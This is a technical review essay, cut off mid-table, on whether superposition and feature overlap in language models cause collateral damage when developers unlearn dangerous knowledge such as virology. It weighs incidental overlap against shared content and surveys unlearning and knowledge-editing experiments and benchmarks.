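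A better estimate would solve this particular problem. If features can't be negative and no more than two are active at once, only the virus and French features both at 1 can produce (0.5, 0.866). An edit based on this inference would subtract the whole virus feature and leave French intact. Compressed sensing matters for deletion because it describes when such an inference is possible in larger layers. It isn't always possible even here. As Shi and colleagues point out, no method can distinguish a text that activates all three features equally from an empty one, because the features' directions cancel out.

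### What happens on dangerous text

Co-activation is rare across all inputs, but the developer needs the deletion to work on the inputs where the virus feature is active. A text about growing viruses is also in some language and format and touches on several other biology topics, so the virus feature is nearly always active alongside other features. Sparsity therefore does more to protect harmless text than to ensure that a conditional edit removes its target.

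The errors should be smaller in a wide layer than in the plane. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, so k other features, each with a value of 1, shift the estimate of the target by about √(k/4,096). Suppose the edit acts only when this estimate is above 0.5. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that interference is normally distributed, which predicted failure rates well in Vompa's simulations when failures were rare.

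| Other active features | Typical error in the estimate | Chance of acting when the target is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | about 3 in a billion |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 7 in 10,000 |
| 300 | 0.27 | about 3 in 100 |

With 100 other features active, the edit would typically remove between 84 and 116 per cent of the target.

A false alarm on one feature does little harm, but false alarms add up when the developer deletes a whole subject. With 400 dangerous features to delete and 300 harmless ones active, the conditional edit would wrongly act on about 13 of the 400, which by this rough calculation removes 1.6 per cent of the activation vector's squared length. Projecting out all 400 directions would remove about 10 per cent. With only 100 harmless features active, the conditional edit would usually leave the vector unchanged.

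Under these assumptions, the argument from sparsity is largely right about conditional edits. The assumption that the active features are an arbitrary selection with unrelated directions is the most doubtful, because features from the same field often appear together.

### Concepts from the same field

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models put features that appear together at right angles when there was room. They therefore suggest that, within a single subject, one might be able to treat features as if they weren't in superposition. If language models follow this pattern, a fixed edit aimed at virology would spare much of harmless biology and do its damage in unrelated subjects. In this best case for the reply from sparsity, a conditional edit could avoid most of that damage too, because unrelated subjects are seldom active when the edit acts.

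But in one experiment, the models had only two dimensions for three pairs of features, and the two features in each pair were always active together. When the features were active on at most about 5 per cent of inputs, the models kept all six and placed the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs began to merge. For a merged pair a and b, the model kept only the combined direction (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference between them.

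If a dangerous feature and a harmless one merged in this way, no edit to that layer could remove one and keep the other, because the two would no longer be distinct there. Merging seems unlikely for specialised virology, since each of its features is active on far fewer than 5 per cent of inputs, and a more realistic worry is that these features are stored side by side with harmless ones.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested this with real text. They divided Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block. They then trained a ReLU network, the same kind Elhage and colleagues had used, to compress and reconstruct these lists. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight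 decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training.

Clustering can help the network because interference between words that appear together is often useful. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be too, so a positive overlap between their vectors pushes the readout for "Christmas" in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Relying on shared patterns also needs smaller weights. In m dimensions, it requires vectors with a total squared length of only about m, while storing d features separately and filtering out the interference requires around d.

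The clearest case was the word "Beatles". When a text contained only that word, the network reconstructed almost nothing. On ordinary text, its reconstructions explained more than half of the variance in whether the word appeared. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the blocks containing "Beatles", and words such as the band members' surnames supplied much of the evidence. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

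This would be a problem for deletion, even with a conditional edit. Suppose that a layer stores a harmless vaccine feature weakly and relies on nearby virus features to raise its readout to a usable level. A perfect conditional edit would remove the virus features and leave the vaccine direction untouched, but the vaccine readout would still fall to its level without their support, which for a word like "Beatles" is close to nothing. Sparsity would offer no protection, because the damage would occur on exactly the inputs where the edit acts. Unusual combinations are harder still, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", where a network has to recognise Christmas without support from the features that usually accompany it.

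The two studies are compatible. In Elhage and colleagues' toy data, features that appeared together took independent values, whereas in real text the presence of one word is often good evidence for another. The arrangement of features also depends on the layer's width. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months of the year became nearly orthogonal while Roman numerals were still clustered. A single layer could therefore separate the concepts of one field and cluster those of another.

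Specialised virology terms seem more like "Beatles" than like the months, because they are rare and tend to appear in similar contexts. That suggests they would cluster, but the evidence is indirect. Prieto and colleagues studied a network that ignores word order and only reconstructs lists of words, and they haven't worked out in general when features cluster rather than separate.

### Unrelated concepts that overlap

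In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for interference between concepts with no obvious connection in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 learned directions each, and measured interference as the cosine between two directions. To judge whether two features were related in meaning, they had a language model describe each one and then compared the descriptions numerically. They repeated the analysis with four increasingly strict cut-offs for what counted as unrelated.

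The group selected 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2-Small. For each target, they picked unrelated features that overlapped with it by different amounts and artificially strengthened one of them. This moved the model's next-word prediction towards words associated with the target, and the shift was larger when the overlap was larger. The relationship remained after they controlled for any leftover similarity in meaning. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2-Small than in Pythia-70M. Gemma-2-2B, which is deeper than either, fell between them on the main measure, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference.

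Many of the same pairings occurred in both small models. Gong and colleagues examined 459,229 shared pairs that had an overlap above 0.4 but dissimilar descriptions. One recurring example linked places with data types in programming languages. The researchers had two language models check the pairs for a less obvious connection, such as a common theme or cause, and at least one model found a plausible link in only 27.7 per cent of them. In a separate test, a language model compared each of 3,800 pairs with a pair that had equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. It rated the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In follow-up tests on larger Llama and Gemma models, the pattern carried over for some kinds of concept but not clearly for others.

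The measured shifts support premise 3, that changing one feature affects others whose directions overlap with it. They also make it harder to assume that later layers filter out all such effects. The choice of deletion edit should matter most for pairs of unrelated concepts. A fixed edit would weaken the second concept every time it appeared, while a conditional edit would rarely affect it.

However, lack of room doesn't obviously explain the overlaps. Random directions in GPT-2-Small's 768 dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.04, a tenth of the cut-off for the shared pairs, and random overlaps would have no reason to recur in a second model. Some pairs may reflect patterns in the training text that neither people nor language models recognise, and others may come from the autoencoders. A large cosine also doesn't guarantee interference, since Garg and colleagues constructed layers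 in which all the feature directions point nearly the same way and every feature can still be read out accurately. In the small models, predictions shifted more at higher overlaps, which suggests that overlap does cause some interference there. But Gong and colleagues tuned how strongly they activated each feature, so the size of the shifts is weak evidence of how much interference these pairs cause in normal use.

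## Incidental overlap, shared content and what each predicts

The large overlaps between apparently unrelated concepts in those small models might mean that the concepts have something in common. That would matter a lot for deletion because, according to premise 5, the damage comes from incidental overlap between distinct features, not from shared content, where one feature serves both dangerous and harmless tasks. For example, general knowledge of how infections spread is shared content because it helps people design vaccination programmes and could also help someone cause harm.

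Barez and colleagues argue against clean deletion for reasons that hardly depend on superposition. They say that abilities come from many pieces of knowledge working together, often across fields, and that the same piece can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Deleting the details of software vulnerabilities could even make a model less safe, because it might no longer recognise and avoid similar ones.

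### A network with room for everything

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one, which represents exactly the same features with no interference. We can separate the two causes of damage by imagining the same features deleted from this larger network. Each of its d features has its own dimension, at right angles to all the others. Everything else is the same, including which features are active on each input and how much later layers rely on them. Any damage that occurs only in the trained network came from incidental overlap, and any that also occurs in the larger one came from shared content.

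The split also follows from the model of activations as sums of feature directions, although it is not a published result. Write t_b for how strongly some harmless task relies on feature b, and suppose that a later layer computes the task's output as the inner product of h with t = t_1 w_1 + … + t_d w_d. Projecting out feature a lowers that output by (w_a · h)(w_a · t). If u_b is the overlap between a and b, this equals

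(f_a + the sum, over all other features b, of f_b u_b) × (t_a + the sum, over all other features b, of t_b u_b)

Every term in the product except f_a t_a contains an overlap u_b. In the wide network every overlap is zero, so only f_a t_a remains. This term is the damage due to shared content, and it is nonzero only when the feature is active and the task uses it.

If a question about vaccination relies entirely on the feature for how infections spread, with f_a and t_a both equal to 1, removing that feature eliminates the answer even in the wide network. A French translation that uses only the French feature loses 1/4,096 of its output in a crowded layer where the overlap is 1/64, and loses nothing in the wide network.

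A perfect conditional edit doesn't help with the vaccination question, because the feature is active there and the edit removes it. Sparsity therefore doesn't prevent damage from shared content. A developer could write an edit that acts only on signs of a dangerous purpose. That would spare vaccination, but the knowledge would stay in the model behind a test that attackers could try to fool, much as they do with refusals.

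The wide network is hypothetical, and a real one might not separate its features so cleanly. Shi and colleagues describe a small synthetic classifier in which the learned directions became orthogonal when the network had as many dimensions as classes, and attacks that exploit interference stopped working. But a wider language model would probably use some of its extra dimensions to learn more features.

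### A dangerous procedure made of harmless facts

Some dangerous procedures may consist entirely of individually harmless facts. In the wide network each fact has its own direction, and none of those directions is dangerous. To block the procedure, the developer has to delete at least one of the facts, which harms every other task that needs it. If several routes lead to the same result, the developer has to break all of them. The least harmful deletion is then the least valuable set of facts that breaks every route, and overlap doesn't affect which set that is.

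Representing something by combining features is called composition. In *Distributed Representations*, a short note for Anthropic, Olah (2023) distinguishes it from superposition and argues that the two have very different properties, including how they generalise. For example, a network that describes techniques by pairing one of 100 methods with one of 100 purposes needs only 200 directions to represent 10,000 combinations, so it can easily keep those directions at right angles. If one combination is dangerous, deleting its method also affects the 99 harmless combinations that use it.

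A conditional edit could act only when the dangerous method and purpose appear together, leaving the other 9,999 combinations unchanged. But the model would still contain information about both the method and the purpose and might combine them over several steps of reasoning, so the edit might not remove the dangerous knowledge.

### A dangerous special case of a harmless feature

In a feature hierarchy, deleting a dangerous special case need not damage the general feature, although the hierarchy looks like another case of shared content. Every text that explains how to make a disease more dangerous is also about disease, so the harmless feature is active whenever the dangerous one is. Shi and colleagues review a construction by Chanin and colleagues with two orthogonal directions, w_1 for the general feature and w_2 for the special case. The activation vector is w_1 for a harmless text on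 the subject and w_1 + w_2 for a dangerous one. Projecting out w_2 turns the second vector into the first and leaves the first unchanged.

But the developer first has to find w_2. Averaging the activations of dangerous texts gives w_1 + w_2, and projecting out that direction halves the general feature's readout on harmless texts. Subtracting the average for harmless texts on the same subject from the average for dangerous texts would give w_2 exactly.

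Sparse autoencoders can produce a similar error. Their training penalises total activity, and representing a dangerous text with one learned direction along w_1 + w_2 incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate directions, with equally good reconstruction. As the construction shows, the direction for the general feature can then be inactive on exactly the texts that contain the special case. This effect is called absorption. A developer who switches off the combined direction also removes the general feature from those texts.

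An edit that targets the wrong directions would cause this damage even in the wide network, so the thought experiment requires a developer who knows the true directions.

### A concept spread over several dimensions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) notes that networks trained on toy problems represent some inputs as circles or lattices. Shi and colleagues describe similar circles in language models for the days of the week and the months of the year. To include such concepts, the wide network has to give each one a set of dimensions at right angles to every other concept's, so that deleting a whole concept does no harm to the rest.

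Deleting one value of a concept is harder. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, projecting out the direction for March also removes 75 per cent of the readout for February and April, 25 per cent for January and May, and all of it for September, which is opposite March. The same would happen to a scale on which only one value is dangerous.

Whether extra room would help depends on why the circle exists. If the network uses the circle to calculate with months, both the circle and the damage would remain in the wide network. But Shi and colleagues also mention a rival explanation from Prieto and colleagues, who produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features. Those features would separate given enough room, and one could then delete March by itself.

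### Predictions for real networks

The two explanations also make different predictions about networks that people can build. The table assumes a fixed edit, and its column on incidental overlap also assumes that the feature directions are evenly spread.

| Question | Incidental overlap | Shared content |
|---|---|---|
| Which knowledge suffers? | Mostly unrelated knowledge | Related knowledge that uses the removed features |
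| How does damage vary with the overlap between distinct features? | It grows with the square of the overlap and is zero when there is none | It remains even when there is none |
| How does it vary with the model's width? | It falls roughly as 1/m | It changes little |
| How does it vary with the number of features removed? | It rises by about 1/m for each dimension removed | It rises only when a removed feature is one that harmless tasks use |
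| Does further training on the retain set repair it? | Yes, without bringing back the dangerous knowledge | Only by relearning the shared features, which helps dangerous tasks too |
| Would average benchmarks show it? | Only when the damage is widespread or severe | Hardly, if few questions concern the related subject |

Damage to related knowledge does not settle whether the cause is shared content or incidental overlap, because networks may store correlated features side by side, in which case incidental overlap would harm related knowledge too. Damage to unrelated knowledge is stronger evidence of incidental overlap, provided that researchers check that the method doesn't damage everything. Barez and colleagues note that simply training a model to do worse on the forget set also tends to disrupt irrelevant knowledge. A good control would apply the same method to an equally large set of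 other items.

Overlap is also easy to mismeasure. The table refers to overlap between distinct features, but researchers usually compare whole texts, subjects or named entities. Two of these can have similar activation vectors because the same features are active in both. Li and colleagues, for example, call two entities superposed if their rescaled vectors have a cosine of at least 0.9 in any layer. A shortage of room is unlikely to explain a cosine that high, since random directions in a wide layer barely overlap. The entanglement measures Wybitul and colleagues use also compare whole texts, so they don't distinguish incidental overlap from shared content either.

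Comparing layers of different widths is a cleaner test. If features are evenly spread, removing 400 dimensions would cause an average loss of about 10 per cent in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and about 5 per cent in one with 8,192. The number of features hardly affects this average, so the prediction holds even if the wider model represents more of them. It fails if the dangerous subject also occupies twice as many dimensions in the wider model, because the developer then has to remove 800 and the average loss stays at about 10 per cent. Researchers would therefore have to measure how many dimensions the subject occupies at each width.

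Comparing layers within one model might provide a similar test. Hu and colleagues found that facts overlapped less in early layers than in later ones, and suggested that early layers handle simple grammatical features that are active more often. If incidental overlap causes the damage, removing the same number of dimensions should do more harm in later layers. But later layers also do different work, so this comparison is harder to interpret than one between models of different widths.

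The two explanations also differ on whether the order of removal matters. Under shared content, a developer could start with the features that only dangerous tasks use and stop before reaching the shared ones, doing no damage. Under evenly spread overlap, every dimension removed does about the same damage. Both explanations predict that damage builds up over successive deletions, so the build-up that Barez and colleagues describe does not favor either one.

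Retraining on vaccination distinguishes the two explanations. If the damage came from incidental overlap, retraining can rearrange the surviving features in the remaining dimensions so that they recover without the dangerous ones. If the vaccination questions depended on a deleted feature, however, retraining has to rebuild that feature or an equivalent, which dangerous tasks can then use again.

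Li and colleagues found that repairing damaged items partly revived the ones they had removed. They attribute this to superposition, though shared content would predict it more directly. A third possibility is that the removed items were only hidden, as was probably true in cases Barez and colleagues cite, where training on a little harmless, unrelated text restored supposedly deleted knowledge. A fair test would check whether repair training on related text brings back more than the same amount of training on unrelated text.

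Overall benchmark scores are poor at detecting either kind of damage. Suppose 2 per cent of a test's questions are about immunology, and the model's accuracy on those falls by 20 percentage points. The overall score drops by 0.4 points, which most people would dismiss as noise. Thinly spread interference may go unnoticed because a feature can lose several per cent of its readout without changing any answers. As deletion removes more dimensions, many answers could start to change at around the same time.

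### What counts as one feature

A critic could object that the distinction depends on how one counts features. What one person describes as a single feature for how infections spread, with two uses, another might describe as two features, one for each use, whose directions overlap by 0.95. The same damage would then come from shared content on the first description and from overlap on the second. Elhage and colleagues' preferred definition doesn't settle which description is right, because a sufficiently large network might devote a separate neuron to each use.

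Existing tools don't settle whether an overlap is incidental or reflects shared content. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset with exactly two true features, on which a dictionary of 1,000 random directions scored better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two. They also report that Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions a first had learned from GPT-2. About four simpler components per direction accounted for 55 per cent of the variance, which suggests that a single feature may divide into several when examined in more detail.

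*Relational Composition* (2024) suggests that a network may use some vectors as labels that tie pieces of information together. These vectors need not correspond to any property of the input, so a researcher who looks only for meaningful directions might miss them. If the danger lies in which facts the network ties together, there may be no dangerous feature to count.

The best reply is that the predictions differ whatever one calls the features. Someone who insists on two features with an overlap of 0.95 still has to explain why a wider layer doesn't separate them, and why restoring the harmless one restores the dangerous one. One can even state the distinction without counting features. Train the same kind of network on the same data at several widths, remove the same number of dimensions for the same subject from each, and fit the damage to a harmless ability with

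damage = A + B/m

Here B/m estimates the damage due to incidental overlap and A the damage due to shared content, if the edits are equally well targeted. If the damage were 12 per cent at a width of 2,048 and 7 per cent at 4,096, then A would be 2 per cent, and incidental overlap would account for the other 5 percentage points in the wider network.

The objection is still partly right, because a network with spare capacity might store the shared knowledge twice, once for each use. A would then shrink as the network grew. But deleting the copy for dangerous uses would leave the other copy, which contains the same information about how infections spread. The network would still answer the vaccination questions correctly, but a malicious user could still get most of what they wanted from it.

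### What would count against the argument

The most direct evidence against the argument from superposition would be that deletion does the same damage at every width when the subject, the method and the number of dimensions are held fixed. That would put B close to zero and undermine premise 5. It would also count against the argument if researchers trained networks in which unrelated features overlapped less, without changing the shared features, and found that deletion did just as much damage.

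A different test could check premise 4, that the change is large enough to matter. Someone could remove several hundred dimensions from a crowded layer with a fixed edit, then check unrelated facts one by one, especially those whose features overlap most with the removed directions. If those facts all survived, the overlap would be real but unimportant in practice. A conditional edit that damaged nothing else would refute the strong claim that every method must do some damage, but fixed edits could still be harmful.

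## Experiments on where the damage falls

Wybitul and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether entanglement causes collateral damage. They trained six language models on the same text, making biology more separate from other subjects in some models than in others, and then tried to delete biology from all six. Deletion did less damage in the models where biology was more separate. All six models had the same width, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage would disappear in a wider network.

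### Six models that store biology differently

The models are small, with 254 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions per layer. They were trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wybitul and colleagues sorted the articles by topic into three groups. Biology, with about 3.7 per cent of the tokens, was the forget set. Medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment made up an adjacent group, and everything else was the retain set.

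To control the separation they used selective gradient masking, which other researchers had developed to confine a subject to one part of a network. In each of the 16 layers they set aside a small biology subnetwork, consisting of 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another). Training then followed three rules:

- On a biology text, the whole network makes the predictions, but training updates only the biology subnetwork.
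- On a random 10 per cent of the other texts, the biology subnetwork is off, so the rest of the network has to learn to manage without it.
- On the remaining texts, training works normally and updates everything.

The first rule keeps most of the weights from learning anything from biology articles, and the second keeps the model from relying on the biology weights when it processes ordinary text. A developer could then delete biology by switching off its subnetwork, but Wybitul and colleagues left it on because they used masking only to produce models with different degrees of separation. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training.

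To check that masking had worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over each of 1,024 sample texts and compared the resulting clouds of points for different subjects. By all three statistical measures, biology moved further from the retain set as masking increased, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 per cent. Biology also moved away from the adjacent subjects, about two-thirds as much. Although masking treated the adjacent and retain groups alike, they drifted apart too, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect this happened because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some unlabelled biology.

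### Deleting biology from all six

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict retain text better and biology text worse:

L = loss on retain text − λ · weighted loss on biology text

The weighting concentrates on the words that the model predicts most confidently.

Weight divergence regularisation never uses the biology text. It trains the model on retain text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values:

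L = loss on retain text − λ · √(average squared change in a weight)

The retain text protects whatever knowledge it exercises, and the rest decays as the weights move.

The third method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. It works on the activations h at one chosen layer. On forget text it pushes them towards a random direction r, and on retain text it holds them at their original values h_0:

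L = ‖h(forget text) − c r‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h_0(retain text)‖²

In this experiment, c was 20, α was 100, and training changed the neuron weights in only three layers. RMU in effect trains the network to apply a conditional edit. If training succeeds, later layers receive something close to noise when the text is about biology and the usual activations otherwise.

The six models started with different losses, so Wybitul and colleagues measured how far each model's losses rose. The table compares the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

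| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models, compared with normal training | Cost to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping margins of error | Lower on average, with overlapping margins of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

RMU did very little damage to the knowledge meant to be retained, roughly a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation. The model with 20 per cent masking also broke the pattern under RMU, doing about as well as the most separated models.

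Because the data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, the results are good evidence that how a model stores two subjects affects how cleanly a developer can delete one of them. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because the researchers' measures compare whole texts and so can't separate incidental overlap from shared content. Masking may have reduced the overlap between distinct features, but it may also have led the network to store some shared knowledge twice, once in the biology subnetwork and once outside it. Deleting one copy would then leave the other intact, which would reduce the damage to retained knowledge even if the angles between distinct features had stayed the same.

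Masking also confines biology to particular weights, as intended. If the model hardly uses those weights for history articles, changing them hardly affects history, even if feature directions overlap. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have altered properties of the models other than entanglement. The models also had different starting points, so a rise of 0.4 in the loss might correspond to more lost knowledge in one model than in another.

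Unlearning damaged performance on the adjacent subjects more than on the retain set, as expected if those subjects share content with the deleted material. But the unlearning methods trained on retain text to preserve performance on it, and never on adjacent text, which could also explain the difference. Under weighted gradient ascent, separation reduced the damage to both by about the same factor, which doesn't favour either explanation.

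### Networks with readable weights

A language model's weights don't reveal which pieces of knowledge they store, so it is hard to tell whether a deletion removed anything. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, got around this by studying two-layer networks trained on logical formulas such as

(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)

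The network receives a list of true and false values and is trained to determine whether they make the formula true. Each bracketed clause stands for one piece of knowledge. After training, the first layer's weights show the clauses. Some neurons have large positive weights on a clause's variables and push the output towards "true". Others push it towards "false", which cancels false alarms from variables that don't complete any clause. One neuron can serve several clauses, so these networks can be polysemantic. But they had only four to eight clauses to store, so they weren't obviously short of capacity.

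Kodama and colleagues used three methods to delete one or two clauses from each network. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one, using only data without the target clause. The researchers chose settings for each method that stopped the network from ever recognising the target clause while keeping its recognition of the other clauses as high as possible.

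Afterwards they trained the networks further on the retained clauses alone and checked whether the target came back. In the table, a weight change of 0 means the weights for the clauses kept their original pattern, and 1 means the new pattern is unrelated to the old one. The target counts as having come back if the network recognised it at least 80 per cent of the time within 60 rounds of training.

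| Method | Weight change | Target came back: clauses with no variables in common | Target came back: clauses with some variables in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 0.003 to 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.97 to 1.01 | 0% | 6% |

Gradient ascent and the task vector left the target clause and all the others almost exactly where they had been. Both methods changed the weights just enough to stop the target from affecting the output, and further training undid the change. After a task-vector deletion, training on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back towards their original values, which random drift would not do. Distillation removed the target's old pattern, but it also replaced the pattern for the retained clauses, so it is closer to retraining than to targeted deletion.

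The target was more likely to come back when the clauses shared variables, which fits the prediction that repairing shared content also revives the dangerous knowledge. But with gradient ascent, the target also came back in nearly half the networks whose clauses shared no variables. A deleted item's return is therefore poor evidence of shared content unless researchers have first shown that the deletion removed the item.

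It is hard to estimate collateral damage from these networks, because Kodama and colleagues chose settings that spared the retained clauses and don't give separate accuracy figures for them. Limited room in the networks may have mattered, since the distilled networks relearned the target within about 17 rounds when they trained on it alone, but never within 60 when they trained on all the clauses together. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new arrangement doesn't easily accommodate another clause.

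### Overlap between stored facts

Two years earlier, Hu and colleagues had measured overlap in full-sized language models, although they were studying edits to single facts and not the deletion of a subject. Their shift coefficient p, which they calculated for facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset for testing edits, gives the share of an edit to fact i that carries over to fact j. With q_i as the key for fact i and C as the matrix that rescales the space, the full formula is

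p(i, j) = (q_iᵀ C⁻¹ q_j) / (q_iᵀ C⁻¹ q_i)

The coefficient is 1 for a fact paired with itself and 0 if the two keys are orthogonal after rescaling. It predicts interference exactly, but only within one layer and for edits of this form. It also predicts that the earliest edits in a series are damaged most, because every later edit interferes with them. These predictions come from algebra, and the main experiments measured the coefficients rather than how many answers went wrong after real edits.

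Hu and colleagues compared models by the kurtosis of the coefficients, treating a higher value as a sign of weaker superposition. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with size within each family. The GPT-2 and Pythia models had higher kurtosis than the Llama-2 models despite having fewer parameters, so kurtosis doesn't depend on size alone.

Kurtosis is an awkward measure of superposition because it does not depend on the overall scale of the overlaps. Overlaps between random directions follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3 regardless of the layer's width. A much higher value requires a few pairs that overlap far more than the rest. If one pair in a thousand overlapped completely and the others behaved like random directions, the kurtosis would be about 250 in 1,000 dimensions and about 640 in 4,000, because the background overlap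 shrinks while the exceptional pairs stay the same.

Something similar seems to have happened in the real models. Most coefficients shrank as the models grew, but those for a few pairs, such as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, stayed close to 1. Hu and colleagues concluded that the facts in those pairs were closely related. The shrinking coefficients resemble the B/m term in the formula A + B/m, and the persistent ones resemble A. They named superposition as the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails, but the worst interference they predicted is between facts that seem to share content. The few large values also conflict with the proof in Guo's thesis, which treats the overlaps between keys as normally distributed with variance 1/m.

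Later work on editing has found more cases where the overlap comes from shared content. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) describes an experiment that edited two facts in GPT-J, one after the other or together. When both facts were about the same subject, the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The editing method computes the key from the subject alone, so the two facts had almost identical keys. *SetKE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 3,000 cases where facts have elements in common. Every editing method tested got worse as the number of such facts rose.

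Other studies point to causes that have little to do with overlap. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites evidence that the editing method ROME computes its keys in two inconsistent ways, and that this contributes to the collapse of heavily edited models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concerns overattention, in which an edited model attends too much to the subject of the edit. Earlier researchers had linked overattention to errors about unrelated facts. A single mask over the weights, trained to reverse a small set of edits, restored the original answer for more than 80 per cent of those edits and 70 per cent of new ones, so the original facts had evidently stayed in the model. If overattention causes much of the damage, the angle between two facts is a poor predictor of whether editing one will harm the other.

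### Damage by distance from the target

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, researchers usually checked for collateral damage by comparing a model's score on WMDP, which measured what it had forgotten, with its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions used to measure what it had kept. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as able to lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly lowering MMLU scores. But an average over many subjects can't show whether the losses are concentrated in, say, harmless biology.

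Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built RippleBench to measure how unlearning affects accuracy on topics at graded distances from the target. They reduced WMDP's 1,273 biology questions to 584 topics, found the Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic, and had a language model write 352,961 questions about them. They then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. With all eight, accuracy fell most on topics close to the target.

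The methods differed more on distant topics. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance under ELM, but stayed well below the original model's at every distance under GradDiff and TAR. Incidental overlap should cause damage to unrelated knowledge, but all eight methods started from the same model with the same overlaps, so the large differences between them must come from how each method changes the weights.

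Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test with ELM on three more models and with RMU on one of them. For each method, the damage had nearly the same size and shape in every model. One of the models, Yi-34B, has layers 7,168 dimensions wide, compared with 4,096 in the other three. If the damage were inversely proportional to width, it should have been about 43 per cent smaller in Yi-34B. The similarity is some evidence against incidental overlap as the main cause, but the comparison is imperfect because training doesn't remove a fixed number of dimensions, and biology may take up more of them in a larger model.

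Their measure of distance is also imperfect. The closest articles to "Agent Orange" included an album of that name and, a little further away, one on blood oranges. Still, when people judged which of two topics was closer to a third, they agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time if one was near and the other distant. More seriously, accuracy fell much less on the nearest topics than on the original WMDP questions. The methods may have suppressed answers to particular questions more than the knowledge behind them. If so, deleting that knowledge thoroughly could do more damage than this test found.

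In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject. They ran a separate deletion for each of the 100 sets, using three methods on two models with seven or eight billion parameters. On average, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on other subjects. This order held for every combination of model and method. It could not have arisen simply because some subjects were more fragile, since each subject was the target in ten runs and not the target in the other 90.

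For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity after deletion, as a multiple of the original | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Gradient ascent lowered scores by 3.6 points on related knowledge and 2.9 points on unrelated knowledge, a small difference. Shared content alone would not predict so much damage to unrelated subjects. Incidental overlap could explain it, but so could the method, since gradient ascent has no term to protect other knowledge and tends to disrupt the whole model. The other two methods did much less damage, but they also raised perplexity on the forget set to at most 1.65 times its original value.

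Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before deleting anything. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the forget set and the test passages, with more distant passages suffering less damage. For Llama, predictions based only on the average positions of the two sets had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage. These positions came from a separate, much smaller model, so they reflect similarity of meaning and not overlap inside the edited model. The result is consistent with damage caused by shared content, but also with damage caused by incidental overlap if the edited model stores related features close together.

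In a separate 2026 study of sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues found that removing a model's knowledge of some entities also degraded its knowledge of others with similar internal representations. We would expect this result under either explanation.

### Where the boundary lies

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used narrower targets and a finer scale of closeness to the target. One target was a set of 25 facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The closest retained knowledge concerned the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Another 15 tiers ranged from similar spacecraft and disasters to more distant accidents and missions. A target fact counted as forgotten only if the model did not correctly answer any version of the question, including reversed questions and ones that never named the disaster.

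The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after training on a simple dataset of direct questions about the target and questions about related topics. The first column gives the share of target facts that the model could still be made to reveal with at least one question. The other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Target facts still known | The shuttle itself | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | General knowledge |
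|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 86 |
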